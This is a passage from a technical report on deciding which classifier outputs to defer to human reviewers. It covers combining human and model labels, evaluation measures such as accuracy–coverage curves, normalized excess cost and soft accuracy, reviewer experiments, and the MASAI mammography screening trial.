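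BayesJudge combines these judgements with people's labels, accounting for each person's typical errors, and produces probabilities for A, B and a tie. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 1,000 pairs of summaries with labels from eight people and a language model. The entropy of its probabilities had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the entropy of the human votes. When the pairs were divided into fifths from least to most uncertain according to BayesJudge, the average human entropy was 0.42, 0.78, 0.70, 0.74 and 0.84 nats. BayesJudge therefore identified the clearest pairs well but ranked the others much less well.

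The human votes were also part of BayesJudge's input, so some of the correlation is automatic. The correlation doesn't show that BayesJudge could predict disagreement on a pair that nobody has judged. Zhang and colleagues leave the use of BayesJudge for routing to future work.

Adding the language model's judgements also changed whose preferences BayesJudge predicted best. Its accuracy in predicting experts' withheld labels rose from 43.7% to 65.3%, but its accuracy for crowd workers fell from 68.9% to 42.3%. The test included only three experts, five crowd workers and one language model, so it can't establish a general pattern. But it suggests a risk for developers whose reviewers are meant to represent ordinary users, because adding a model's labels may make the system worse at predicting those users' preferences.

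### Dividing a budget between people and models

A project with a fixed budget has to decide how many labels to buy from people and how many from models. Yang and colleagues describe QUORUM as a method that optimises this split and allows several labels per item.

Extra model labels add less information when the models share errors. SynthAVE's 21 votes per item cost $290.50 in total. Doubling the panel to 42 judges with the same error correlation would double the cost but raise effective votes only from 2.56 to 2.66. A second expert for the 1,416 contested items would cost more, but could reveal how often the first expert was wrong.

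Some of the human labels should also go to randomly chosen items, including those on which the models agree, because a project that reviews only disagreements can't measure the errors its models share. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, use a random sample to correct statistics calculated from a language model's labels. For each item i, they replace the model's value gᵢ with

gᵢ + (Sᵢ/πᵢ)(Yᵢ − gᵢ)

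Yᵢ is the human label, πᵢ is the chance that the item is in the sample, and Sᵢ is 1 if it is in the sample and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model labels 300 of 1,000 comments as hateful, and people check a random 100 of the 1,000. The model labels 30 of these 100 as hateful and people label 36, a difference of 6. Each checked comment represents ten, so the corrected total is 300 + 10 × 6 = 360.

The value gᵢ can be the model's hard label or the probability it gives to a class. Wang and Li compared the two for three language models on three datasets, which covered opinion in news, hate speech and reports of protests. With the same number of human labels, using probabilities instead of hard labels in this correction reduced the error of their regression estimates by 3.4% to 20.8%. For all three models, the probabilities were also closer than the hard labels to the human label distributions on the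 two datasets with several human labels per text.

This correction works on average even if every model makes the same mistake, because the human labels in the sample don't depend on whether the models agree. It corrects the count of hateful comments but doesn't identify which unchecked comments are mislabelled, so a platform that has to decide about each comment still needs a router.

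## How should a routing system be tested?

A router should be tested by comparing it with other ways of choosing the same number of items for review. Checking a random sample of decisions shows how many errors the system makes, but not whether reviewing other items would have prevented more.

### The accuracy–coverage curve

An *accuracy–coverage curve* shows how accuracy changes with the share of items the classifier decides. The developer ranks the test items by the router's score, defers the top 5%, then the top 10% and so on, and calculates accuracy each time. Some researchers measure accuracy only on the items the classifier keeps, as Khurana and colleagues did for Crowd-Calibrator. Others, such as Nguyen and colleagues, count every decision, including the reviewers' mistakes.

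These two versions can rank routers in opposite orders. The earlier example had 100 items of each of four kinds, A, B, C and D. The classifier is correct on 97% of A and C and 60% of B and D, while reviewers are correct on 98% of A, 97% of B, and 55% of C and D. The table gives the accuracy of the whole system for routers that defer items in different orders. "Benefit" is reviewer accuracy minus classifier accuracy. A router defers equal numbers of kinds that tie. A and B count as equally contested, as do C and D.

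| Coverage | Random order | Least confident first | Most contested first | Largest benefit first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 78.5% | 78.5% | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| 75% | 77.9% | 82.5% | 72.6% | 87.8% |
| 50% | 77.4% | 86.5% | 66.8% | 88.0% |
| 25% | 76.8% | 81.4% | 71.5% | 86.8% |
| 0% | 76.3% | 76.3% | 76.3% | 76.3% |

Comparing routers only by accuracy on the items the classifier keeps can lead a developer to choose the worse one. At 50% coverage, the router that defers the least confident items leaves A and C with the classifier, which gets 97% of them right. The router that defers by benefit leaves C and D, and the classifier gets only 78.5% of those right. Deferring by benefit still produces fewer errors overall because the reviewers get items they can answer.

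Many papers reduce the curve to its average over all levels of coverage, including levels that nobody would use. A platform with enough reviewers for 5% of its posts should compare routers at 95% coverage.

### What a router has to beat

A routing system should be compared with the classifier alone, people alone and random deferral. On the whole-system curve, the classifier alone is the point at 100% coverage, people alone are the point at 0%, and random deferral is the straight line between them. This last comparison matters most when people are more accurate than the classifier, because even random deferral then raises accuracy. In the CIFAR-10H experiment with 20 annotators, the method with separate heads raised accuracy from 88.8% to 96.1% by deferring 47% of the images. Deferring a random 47% would have given about 91.6%, so 2.8 of the 7.3 points gained did not depend on which images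 the method chose.

Deferral by model confidence is usually a harder baseline to beat, and it needs no extra training. The new method and the baseline have to be compared at the same coverage, unlike in Dang and colleagues' experiment, where the new method deferred far more images than the baseline.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, also calculated an upper limit on a router's accuracy. The task was to decide whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. On the images used to tune the router, a single volunteer was right 96.1% of the time and the model 97.2%. A perfect router, which chose the right answer whenever either of them gave it, would have reached 99.4%. No real router can reach that limit, because part of it comes from luck. If a person and a model each guess independently between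 two classes, at least one of them is right 75% of the time, but nothing in the image shows which one.

A fair comparison must also give both sides the same tools. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) studied datasets of English sentences translated into formal logic. They checked 275 FOLIO items and found wrong formulas in 42.5% of them. They then used a language model to pick out suspicious items for people to review. They report that, with this guidance, people need to review fewer than 20% of the items to make 90% of the dataset correct, compared with over 76% without it.

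The 76% figure is what random review should require, because cutting the share of wrong formulas from 42.5% to 10% means finding about 76% of them. But reviewing 20% of the items can fix at most 20 percentage points of errors, which would leave 22.5% of the formulas wrong. The rest of the improvement must come from the language model, which also rewrites formulas. The baseline should therefore be random review after the same rewriting. Gemma 4, one of the models tested, matched the corrected formula for 74.2% of the FOLIO items when it translated from scratch. With those translations, random review would have to cover about 61% of the items to reach 90%. Guided review still seems to require much less reviewing, but the difference is smaller than the published comparison suggests.

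### Two classifiers with ten errors each

All of these accuracy figures weight every error equally. Suppose classifiers X and Y each make 10 errors on the same 100 items, so both are 90% accurate. Annotators split 55 to 45 on ten of the items, a *vote margin* of 0.1, and are unanimous on the other 90, a margin of 1. X errs only on the ten split items, and Y errs only on unanimous ones. If each error is weighted by the item's vote margin, X's errors total 10 × 0.1 = 1 and Y's total 10 × 1 = 10.

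When there are two possible answers, the margin is how much more often a random annotator agrees with the majority answer than with the other one. On a 55–45 item, those rates are 55% and 45%, so the margin is 0.1. On average, X's errors therefore cause one extra disagreement with a random annotator in total, and Y's cause ten.

The classifiers also differ in how much a reviewer could help, but accuracy against the majority label does not show this difference before review. If a router found exactly each classifier's ten errors and sent each error to one reviewer who resembled the annotators, the reviewers would correct all ten of Y's but only about 5.5 of X's.

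Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, turn the same idea into a general measure. Their *normalized excess cost* (NEC) is the cost of the items a classifier gets wrong, divided by the cost of getting every item wrong:

NEC = Σ |Δᵢ| × [item i is wrong] / Σ |Δᵢ|

If every item costs the same, NEC equals the ordinary error rate. Their default cost for items with yes-or-no votes is not the vote margin but the log-odds of the votes, with one vote added to each side:

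Δ = ln((yes votes + 1) / (no votes + 1))

With 20 votes per item, an 11 to 9 split has a weight of 0.18 and a unanimous vote has a weight of 3.04. The NEC is then 0.7% for X and 11.0% for Y. Weighting by vote margin instead would give 1.1% for X and 11.0% for Y.

NEC has been calculated for several real tasks, but only the costs for comments and turkeys come from human votes. The cost for blood pressure is the distance from the diagnostic threshold, and the cost for plants is a language model's confidence rating.

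| Task | Error rate | NEC |
|---|---|---|
| Is this comment toxic? | 5.3% | 1.8% |
| Is this turkey injured? | 6.7% | 4.2% |
| Does this person have high blood pressure? | 21.7% | 14.8% |
| Is this plant wild or cultivated? | 11.7% | 10.4% |

The classifier of toxic comments makes most of its errors where annotators were split, so it resembles X more than Y. But NEC rarely changes which classifier looks best. Its rank correlation with the error rate was about 0.95 to 0.98 across the methods tested. NEC also depends on the choice of cost. For toxic comments, a cost based on entropy gave an NEC of 0.9% instead of 1.8%, so two NEC figures are comparable only if they use the same cost.

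Kang and Mussmann also tried using the costs in training, by giving high-cost items more weight or training only on them. None of these methods consistently reduced NEC on the real datasets, so for now vote-based costs are more useful for testing a system than for building it.

They also recalculated NEC after removing the least confident predictions, and it generally fell as more were removed. A developer can extend this to a whole routing system by adding the reviewers' errors, weighted the same way. By this measure, a router gains little from deferring contested items, because errors on them carry little weight.

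Penalizing errors less when annotators disagree is reasonable if their opinions are the only standard, but wrong if there is a fact independent of those opinions. If dermatologists split evenly over a mole that is cancerous, missing the cancer is as serious as it would be if they had agreed. Kang and Mussmann also warn that comments about a minority group may look ambiguous because few annotators belong to that group. A low penalty would then discount the errors that harm its members most. They recommend checking whether low agreement is concentrated on items about particular groups.

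### Soft accuracy

Another way to use the votes is to score the predicted distribution directly. Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025), in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, define *soft accuracy* as the overlap between the label distribution p and the prediction q, averaged over N items:

soft accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₖ min(pᵢₖ, qᵢₖ)

For the blurry photograph with votes of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and a prediction of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the overlap is 0.7 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.72. The overlap is 1 minus the distance that Baan and colleagues used. It is 1 only when the prediction matches the votes exactly, and it equals ordinary accuracy when the votes on every item are unanimous and every prediction is certain.

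The main advantage of soft accuracy is that people can interpret it. If annotators split evenly between two labels and a model predicts 20% and 80%, soft accuracy is 0.70. A common alternative based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence gives the same prediction 0.93, which looks nearly perfect.

To find out whether such scores match human preferences, Kurniawan and colleagues asked practising lawyers to judge predictions about which areas of law apply to a legal problem. Several areas can apply at once, so the researchers tested *soft micro F1*, a more general score that equals soft accuracy when each item has one label. In the first version of the study, from February 2025, lawyers saw the real label distribution beside a predicted one and chose the one they thought was more accurate. The researchers then compared each method's score with how often lawyers chose its predictions. The correlation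 was 0.61, but the rank correlation was only 0.38 and not statistically significant. The researchers called the relationship modest.

They later replaced this test with one in which 18 lawyers compared the predictions of two training methods, giving about 1,200 judgements. The correlation between soft micro F1 and the lawyers' preferences was 0.80 for methods using RoBERTa and 0.34, again not significant, for methods using the larger LLaMA 3. For RoBERTa, ordinary micro F1 did almost as well, at 0.79, but for LLaMA 3 it had no relationship with the lawyers' preferences. The evidence that soft scores reflect what experts want is still weak, because the test covered only about 13 methods per model and one private dataset.

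Soft accuracy is better suited to testing a model that predicts votes than to testing a whole routing system. A reviewer gives one label, which counts as a 100% prediction for that class. On the blurry photograph, a reviewer who resembles the annotators would have an average soft accuracy of 0.54, while a model that reproduced the votes would score 1. Deferral would look harmful simply because reviewers give a single label. Kang and Mussmann also object that soft scores measure how well predictions match the votes, not how good the decisions are. Correlation between model entropy and human entropy did poorly in the lawyers' tests, but those tests evaluated whole distributions, not the ranking of items by disagreement that a router needs.

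### What people do with deferred items

Most of the deferral experiments described so far are retrospective simulations. They reuse labels that people gave before any router existed, so developers can compare many routers on the same items with almost no extra effort. The results depend on the assumption that people would have given the same answers if a system had sent them the items. Bondi and colleagues tested this assumption with the Serengeti photographs.

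Their router deferred 1,297 of about 150,000 test images, less than 1%. They chose 80 of the deferred images so that the model had classified exactly half of them correctly. They recruited 198 people online, who judged 20 images under each of four conditions. Alongside each image, people saw a message that the model had deferred it, the model's prediction, both, or neither.

People were right 58.4% of the time when they saw no message from the model, and 61.9% of the time when they were told only that the model had deferred the image. Bondi and colleagues suspect that the message made people concentrate harder, but they didn't record how long people took. Showing people the model's prediction reduced average accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%.

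Showing the prediction did harm because it influenced people more when it was wrong. Compared with no message, seeing only the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points on images the model had classified correctly and lowered it by 8.7 points on images it had misclassified. If those effects stayed the same, showing predictions would help if the model was right about more than 63% of the deferred images. The result therefore depends partly on the choice of test images, half of which the model had misclassified. If a system later combines the reviewer's label with the model's probabilities, that is another reason to hide the prediction, because the label should reflect the reviewer's own judgement.

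The experiment also shows that deferral can achieve little when people and the model find the same images hard. Without seeing a prediction, people correctly classified 66.3% of the images the model had right and 50.5% of those it had wrong. The model was right on 57.7% of all 1,297 deferred images. At those rates, people would be right on about 60% of them, so 1,297 reviews would remove only about 25 errors. The volunteers' 96.1% accuracy on ordinary images does not predict this small gain.

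The figure of 25 is a rough estimate. The participants were not the volunteers who had labelled the original photographs, and more practice might have helped them. Two specialists who took the same test also did better when they knew the model had deferred the image, but the other effects differed between them. Bondi and colleagues don't expect the exact pattern to hold for other tasks, so a developer would need to repeat the experiment with the intended reviewers and screen layout.

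### The MASAI trial

A prospective trial tests the whole arrangement on new cases, with reviewers whose decisions are acted on. MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial, is the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson et al., 2026), published in January, reports the trial's final results.

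AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* describes a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading without AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Coverage was therefore zero, because a radiologist read every mammogram and the score determined only whether a second one did too.

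Earlier analyses of the trial found that this arrangement reduced radiologists' reading work by 44% and detected 29% more cancers without increasing false positives, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*. The final results add an outside check on the decisions to send women home by counting *interval cancers*, which screening missed and doctors diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. A trial such as the Spanish one, which reads the same women's exams both ways, can't compare the two methods' interval cancers as easily, because women are treated for any cancer that either method finds.

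HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. The trial was designed to test whether AI support was *non-inferior*, meaning not worse by more than a margin set in advance, and found that it was. AusDoc's headline presents the difference as a 12% reduction. With about 53,000 women per group, the difference is roughly 82 cancers compared with 93, which chance could easily produce. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups, according to epocrates.

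This is strong evidence that the whole system is at least as safe as double reading and takes far less work. It is weaker evidence for the routing itself, because the software also marked suspicious areas on the mammograms. Those marks may have contributed more to the extra cancers detected than the choice of who got a second reader. To separate the two effects, a trial would need another group in which radiologists saw the same marks but the second readings went to randomly chosen women.

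### What the test set needs

Each test item needs several labels from people who resemble the future reviewers. The labels used to simulate the reviewer's answer must be separate from those used to determine the correct answer. Suppose annotators are evenly split between two classes and a test item has three votes. A reviewer drawn from those three votes matches their majority 75% of the time, while a new reviewer would match it only 50% of the time. Using the same votes for both purposes therefore overstates the benefit of deferral on items that divide annotators, where deferral helps least.

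With several labels per item, a developer can also report results separately for items that people agree and disagree about. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) divides its test items this way. A router may do well on clear photographs and badly on contested ones, and an average over all items can hide the difference. The developer should not use the test items to choose the deferral threshold, because the results would then look too good.

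Where an independent truth exists, such as a biopsy result, the test set should include it, since votes alone can't show when most people are wrong. Stored reference answers need checking too. When Brunello and colleagues corrected the FOLIO and MALLS formulas, the measured accuracy of the same three language models rose by 11 to 23 percentage points. For questions of opinion, the label distribution has to be the standard, and the developer should state whose opinions it represents.

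Finally, people have to check a random sample of the items the classifier decided alone. If a platform audits 400 of its 8,000 automatic decisions and finds 8 errors, the estimated error rate is 2%, with a plausible range of about 1% to 4%. The auditors shouldn't see the classifier's answer, since Bondi and colleagues found that seeing a prediction makes people more likely to agree with it.

One auditor per item is not enough when the sample includes contested items. Suppose 10% of the automatic decisions concern items that split people 70 to 30, and the classifier gives the majority's answer every time. A single auditor would disagree with it on 3% of all the decisions. Asking several more people about each item where the auditor and the classifier disagree would show whether the classifier made a mistake or the auditor holds a minority view. Auditors can also make the same mistakes as the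 classifier, so a few of the items where they agree should get extra labels.
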